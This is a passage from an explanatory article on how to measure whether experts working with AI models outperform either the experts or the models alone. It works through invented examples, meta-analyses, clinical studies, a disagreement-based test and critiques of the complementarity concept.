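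If experts become less accurate without a model after working with it, the current gap between their accuracy with and without it is larger than their improvement since it was introduced. Suppose an expert was right in 80 of 100 cases before the model arrived. A year later, the expert is right in 83 of 100 cases with the model and 76 without it. The model's current benefit is 7 cases, but the expert has improved by only 3 since its introduction. The 7-case benefit is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to stop using the model, and the 3-case improvement to a hospital that has not yet bought it.

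An employer can track both figures by measuring experts' unaided performance before introducing the model, then withholding predictions in a small random share of cases while the model is in use. Where withholding predictions could harm patients, experts can instead judge a sample of old cases with known outcomes, though they may try harder on a test than in their ordinary work.

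## Measuring whether expert and model together beat either alone

Comparing experts with and without a model shows whether the model helps them. Researchers also have to score the model alone to find out whether the experts improve on its predictions, because it might do better with nobody overruling it.

### Three scores on the same cases

In the invented example, augmentation takes more than 80 right answers, the expert's own score, and complementarity takes more than 85, the model's.

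The expert alone, the model alone and the two together have to be scored on the same cases and against the same reference standard. A model that was 85% accurate in its developer's tests may be much less accurate on a particular hospital's scans. If the model gives probabilities, researchers should fix the cut-off for "yes" in advance, because choosing the best one afterwards inflates the model's score. The expert working alone should also get a second look at each case, or any improvement from looking twice will be wrongly attributed to working with the model.

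*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* illustrates why the model's own score matters. On five clinical cases, physicians averaged 28.97 points alone and 33.62 with AI. This looks like a clear success, but the AI alone scored 33.80. The physicians gained a lot from the AI, and there is no sign that the AI gained anything from them. (The paper calls the physicians' gain a 116.1% improvement, but it is 16%.)

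### Ceilings and indices

Some researchers also measure what share of the possible gain the expert and model achieve together. In the example, both are wrong in 3 cases, so someone who resolved every disagreement correctly would score 97, or 12 points more than the model's 85.

index = (joint score − better score alone) / (ceiling − better score alone)

A joint score of 88 gives an index of (88 − 85) / (97 − 85) = 0.25. An index of 0 means the expert and model together do only as well as the better of the two alone, and a negative index means they do worse.

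The ceiling of 97 assumes that the final answer is always one of the two original answers. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses perfect accuracy as the ceiling, because discussing a case may lead to a right answer that neither party had. It gives an example of 25 cases in which the AI makes 13 errors, the human 15 and the two together 9. The pair has removed 4 of the AI's 13 errors, or 31%. Both were wrong in 5 cases, so choosing correctly between their answers could have removed at most 8 of the AI's errors. Measured against that lower ceiling, the pair achieved 50% of the possible improvement.

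Neither ceiling is a realistic target. In the earlier version of the example with clear and blurred scans, even a rational decision-maker could reach only 92. A joint score of 88 is 25% of the way from 85 to the ceiling of 97, but 43% of the way from 85 to 92. A low index can therefore mean that the decision-maker could not tell from the cases whether to believe the expert or the model. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions (2026)* proves that comparing the pair's score with the score from taking the better answer in each case is at least as strict as comparing it with the better of the two averages. In the example, a joint score of 88 is 3 points above the better average and 9 points below the score from taking the better answer in each case.

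*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) applies this index to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which 1,621 online participants received written AI advice with explanations. The experiment included the law school questions, which tested logical reasoning, and two tasks on judging the sentiment of a text. On average, participants with advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but they achieved only 21–38% of the gain available from choosing correctly between the human and AI answers. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it, so the overall gain depended on how often the AI was right.

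Conversation with a model seems to work differently. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed 667 people, again not specialists, who answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and chatting with Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone.

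If errors were independent, these averages would imply an index of roughly 0.5 with GPT-4o and 0.9 with Llama. In a conversation, people can ask for a definition or check one step of a calculation, and reach answers that neither they nor the model had at the start, so the 0.9 doesn't mean that people were nearly perfect at choosing between Llama's answers and their own.

### Results across many experiments

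Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the best-known evidence on complementarity in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

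Because those experiments are now old, the same researchers built a system of AI agents that finds new studies of generative AI, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results up to October 2026.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
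| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The 95% confidence intervals for the second difference are −0.39 to −0.07 in the older analysis and −0.52 to −0.18 in the newer one. The analyses share few studies, so the newer one is close to an independent replication. Its weak point is that only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work themselves on just 30 papers at each stage.

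These averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 in tasks where they chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, although this gain was not statistically significant. Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference.

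The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
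| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at deciding when to trust the AI. But people also tend to keep their own answers, which does little harm when those answers are usually better than the AI's.

The newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, casts some doubt on the earlier gain of 0.46 when people are better than the AI. It finds that AI improved people's performance by a wide margin when the AI was stronger alone, but not when the people were. When people are stronger, beating people alone is the same as beating the better of the two, so the newer studies don't clearly repeat the earlier gain. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike in 2024, explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. However, the studies that used explanations or divided the work may have differed in other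 ways.

Most of these experiments did not involve professionals, but a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found a similar pattern. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI did better than either clinicians or AI alone less often than expected.

### Different information and different skills

An expert can improve on a more accurate model only by being right in some cases where the model is wrong. Hemmer and colleagues trace such differences between expert and model to two sources. The two may have different information, as when a radiologist has read the patient's history and the model has only the X-ray, or they may process the same information differently. For example, a model can detect faint variations in an image that people miss, while a person may recognise a rare condition after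 seeing only a few examples.

Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in a separate experiment. In one, people estimated house prices with help from a model that used a table of data about each property, and some of them could also see a photograph. In the other, people classified images with models whose strengths differed from their own to varying degrees. Differences in information and in strengths both increased the possible gain and the gain that people achieved, and people with the model did better than either people or the model alone.

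Different errors only create disagreements, however. If the expert resolves them badly, the difference is wasted or even does harm.

### A test based on disagreements

Campagner and colleagues work out exactly how well an expert has to resolve disagreements. They write each reading as three digits, for the expert's initial judgement, the model's prediction and the final judgement, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For instance, Pr(101) is the share of readings in which the expert was right at first, the model was wrong and the expert ended right. They prove that expert and model together beat both alone if, and only if, two conditions hold:

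Pr(101) − Pr(010) > *L*

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > *L*

Here *L* is Pr(110) − Pr(001), the net loss from cases where the expert and the model gave the same answer and the expert then changed it. If the expert never changes a shared answer, *L* is zero. To beat the model, the expert must then overrule it rightly more often than wrongly, and to beat their own unaided score, they must switch to the model's answer rightly more often than wrongly.

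Both conditions follow from counting readings. The joint score differs from the model's score only in readings where the final judgement is right and the model is wrong (101 and 001), or the reverse (010 and 110). Subtracting the number of readings in the second pair from the number in the first gives the first condition. The same comparison with the expert's initial judgement gives the second.

The three experts in the running example each followed the model in 13 of 29 disagreements.

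| Expert | Overruled the model rightly / wrongly | Switched rightly / wrongly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 / 7 | 10 / 3 | 87 |
| Second | 7 / 9 | 8 / 5 | 83 |
| Third | 4 / 12 | 5 / 8 | 77 |

The first expert meets both conditions and achieves complementarity. The second meets only the condition for augmentation, and the third meets neither.

### Why three of seven clinical studies passed

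Campagner and colleagues applied the test to the seven clinical studies described earlier. In all seven, clinicians who switched to the AI's answer were right more often than wrong, so the result depended on how well they overruled it. The figures below are new calculations from the published counts.

| Study | AI's lead over clinicians (points) | Overruled the AI rightly / wrongly | Together, compared with the better alone (points) | Index |
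|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 3.9 | 202 / 238 | −3.0 | −0.21 |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 10.7 | 71 / 102 | −3.6 | −0.36 |
| Bleeding, colonoscopy video | 10.5 | 410 / 649 | −5.6 | −0.59 |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 3.1 | 336 / 350 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Spine X-ray | −1.0 | 45 / 9 | +9.4 | 0.57 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | −2.7 | 494 / 345 | +1.6 | 0.13 |
| Colorectal lesions | −3.9 | 954 / 251 | +3.4 | 0.33 |

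The three studies that passed are the three in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. But clinicians in those four studies followed the AI in far fewer disagreements than it got right, which suggests that they failed to beat it because they overruled it too often.

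The successes also call for some caution. In the spine study, orthopaedists abandoned 16 right answers they shared with the AI and corrected only 10 shared errors, so *L* was positive. They still passed because they resolved disagreements so well. However, the published counts for this study, like those for the knee MRI and ECG studies, are higher than its design should have produced. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians had 70 more right answers with the AI than alone. Of these, 37 came from changing answers that the AI shared, and a second look without the AI might have produced the same improvement.

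### What overlapping errors and confidence allow

Researchers can estimate the room for complementarity before they test anyone with the model. They need only the expert's accuracy, the model's accuracy and the number of cases that both get wrong. The table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 85% and varies the number of shared errors. The error correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and increases as more of them occur on the same cases.

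| Cases both get wrong | Error correlation | Ceiling | Most the expert can add to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.21 | 100 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 97 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 90 | 5 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 85 | 0 |

In the last row, the expert is never right when the model is wrong, so choosing between their answers can't beat the model.

Even when the ceiling is high, the team needs a way to tell which of two conflicting answers is right. Choosing the party with higher overall accuracy isn't enough, because that selects the same party every time. Confidence can help if each party's confidence tends to be higher when its answer is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine two answers using the confidence attached to each. In their statistical model, no such rule can beat the better party once the correlation between the two parties'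 errors passes a certain threshold.

They checked this on 4,000 pairings of a person with a model, using images in 16 categories and a formula that combined the two answers. In pairings below their threshold, the combination beat the better of the two by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In pairings above the threshold, the gain was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger where the person and the model differed more in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy, rising from 2.1 points in the third of pairings where they differed least to 5.8 in the third where they differed most.

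The direction of these results is more useful than the threshold. The formula for the threshold is exact only when both parties' accuracy is close to chance. Guo, Wu and Yiu explain it inconsistently, because they put the threshold at about 0.8 for two parties who are 80% accurate but say that nearly perfect parties need almost uncorrelated errors. They also exclude conversations that produce new answers.

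Amin and colleagues derive a different limit for experts who report probabilities or numbers. It applies to the expert described earlier who gives the model full weight but double-counts the evidence that expert and model share. The table applies the conditions from Amin and colleagues to the same invented quantities as before, with 8 units of information for the expert and 2 from the base rate.

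| Share of the model's evidence that the expert already has | Model's information at which the two together do best |
|---|---|
| One quarter | Up to 21.5 units |
| One half | Up to 12.4 units |
| Three quarters | Between 5.0 and 9.2 units |
| Nine tenths or more | Never |

The more evidence this expert and the model share, the less the model has to improve before it does better alone. When they share a quarter of the evidence, adding the expert's judgment still improves the predictions of a model that has more than twice as much information as the expert. When they share three quarters, a model does best alone even if it has only slightly more information than the expert.

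### Average experts and individual experts

Most studies compare average scores, which can hide losses among the best experts. Suppose one expert scores 70 alone and another scores 90, while the model scores 85. With the model's help, the first expert scores 86 and the second 88. Their average of 87 beats both the experts' unaided average of 80 and the model's 85, so the result counts as complementarity. But the better expert scores two points lower with the model than without it. A hospital that replaced the weaker expert with the model and had the stronger one work unaided would average 87.5.

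In a classroom experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants managed stock in an online game. On a scale of profit, they averaged 0.534 when a language model advised them, while the same system averaged 0.482 without a human. In the human baseline, where participants had only the recommendation of a conventional ordering formula, they averaged 0.466.

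Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so the researchers could not see directly who had beaten both the model's score and the score they would have earned alone. They proved that comparing the two groups gives a minimum for the share of people who did. Suppose the model alone earns 50, and 70% of people with its advice earn more than 50, but only 30% of people without it do. Even if everyone in that 30% would also have earned more than 50 with the advice, another 40% earned more than 50 only because of it, so they beat both scores. In the experiment, the minimum was between 30% and 60% of participants, depending on the game. These figures describe results in a single game, which also depend on luck.

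The human baseline also depends on whether it measures individuals or groups. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected several people's answers to each question. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time, and the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. A hospital should use individual accuracy as its baseline if one radiologist reads each scan, and group accuracy if several confer.

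### Costs and time

An expert and model together can be more accurate than the model alone and still do more harm, if their errors are more serious. Suppose that on the same cases the model alone misses 5 cancers and raises 10 false alarms, while the expert with the model misses 8 cancers and raises 4 false alarms. Working together reduces the errors from 15 to 12. But if a missed cancer counts as 5 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the total harm is 44 for the expert with the model and 35 for the model alone.

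The cost of an expert's time can also change whether expert and model together beat either alone. If a reading costs $10, as Agarwal and colleagues assumed, having an expert review all 100 cases costs $1,000. A joint score of 88 is three more right answers than the model would give alone, so each extra right answer costs about $333. Whether this is worth paying depends on what a wrong answer costs. Researchers should therefore decide before the study how to weigh errors and time, and report complementarity on that measure as well as on accuracy.

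### Uncertainty about which is better

If a study uses the higher of two estimated scores as its baseline, that baseline will be slightly too high on average. Suppose the expert and the model are both 80% accurate, and the study estimates each figure with an independent standard error of 3 points. The higher estimate will average 81.7%, so a pair that is also exactly 80% accurate will seem to do 1.7 points worse than the baseline. This could explain part of the average loss in the meta-analyses, but probably not most of it, because the losses are concentrated where the AI was better. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the joint score with each baseline separately and reporting complementarity only if the joint score beats both.

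Showing that expert and model together beat either alone also takes a lot of data. For example, an expert working alone might be right in 80 of 100 cases and the model in 85, with the model right in 17 cases the expert gets wrong and wrong in 12 the expert gets right. If the expert switches to the model's answer in 11 of those 17 cases and 3 of those 12, the expert's score rises to 88. Detecting that 3-point lead over the model with 80% probability requires about 1,300 independent readings, even when both are scored on the same cases.

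A result may also depend on the cases chosen. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the written-advice experiment, treating its questions as a sample from all those the researchers could have asked. The finding that people with AI beat both baselines held for the two sentiment tasks but not for logical reasoning. A claim about "radiologists reading chest X-rays" likewise requires an analysis that accounts for variation among X-rays as well as among radiologists.

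### When the model is far better than the expert

As models improve, complementarity becomes harder to achieve and less informative. Suppose the expert is still right in 80% of cases, the model is now right in 99%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in about 21 cases per hundred, and the expert is right in only about 1 in 26 of those disagreements, so the expert could raise accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. To raise it at all, the expert would have to be right more than half the time when overruling the model, which would mean overruling it very rarely and with good reason.

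Xu and colleagues found something close to this with lay people and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. The model was right on 68.9% of questions. On another 8.9%, the model was wrong but the human majority was right. Choosing between their answers according to confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%, less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to decide which questions to give to people.

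Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise broader objections to complementarity. It is relative, so an expert who is right 55% of the time and a model that is right 58% of the time achieve it by reaching 60% together, which may still be useless. Nobody can achieve it with a perfect model, even though a doctor who always deferred to that model would give perfect diagnoses. An overall gain can also hide worse results for some groups of patients. Because researchers need the right answers to calculate complementarity, it can't help a doctor decide about the patient in front of them. Ferrario and colleagues also find existing theories too general, including Hemmer's account of the sources of complementarity and the framework in Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision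 making*.

Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable. A patient or regulator has to judge whether to accept the conclusions that a doctor reaches with a model. If doctors using the same procedure have repeatedly done better than both doctors alone and the model alone, that is a reason to accept their conclusions, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Other evidence includes tests on the intended patients, error rates in different groups, and monitoring after the model is updated. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report the effort that a gain requires. Treating complementarity as one kind of evidence removes the paradox of the perfect model, but it doesn't settle how much weight complementarity should carry against the other evidence.

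Some decisions also cannot be fully automated for legal or ethical reasons. For these, Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation may be the more useful measure.

### The value of what the expert knows

When a joint score fails to beat the model, either the expert had nothing to add or the procedure wasted what the expert knew. Guo and colleagues, whose method for measuring what a model can add to an expert's judgement appeared earlier, can also apply it in the other direction:

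value of the expert's judgement = best score using the model and the expert − best score using the model alone

In the running example, the expert's judgement adds nothing if the 12 cases where only the expert is right cannot be told apart from the 17 where only the model is right. If the decision-maker can see which scans are blurred, the best score rises from 85 to 92, so the expert's judgement is worth 7 points, even if real experts have never reached 86.

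Guo and colleagues demonstrated the method on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the reference standard. Radiologists' written reports contained information missing from each of five models' predictions, and vice versa. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people tried to detect fake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and people's own judgements about 15%. Judgements people made with the AI contained only about 30%, so people failed to use much of the information in the AI's predictions.

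New information does not help unless people can recognise it. In a further experiment, 421 online participants estimated house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. Two models were equally accurate, but one also used two features that the researchers had made meaningless to participants, so its predictions contained more information that participants lacked. When the display highlighted where a model added new information, the more informative model reduced people's errors by 6.9 percentage points and the other by 5.3. The published averages imply that, without the highlights, the more informative model reduced errors slightly less than the other, by about 5.9 points compared with 6.3.
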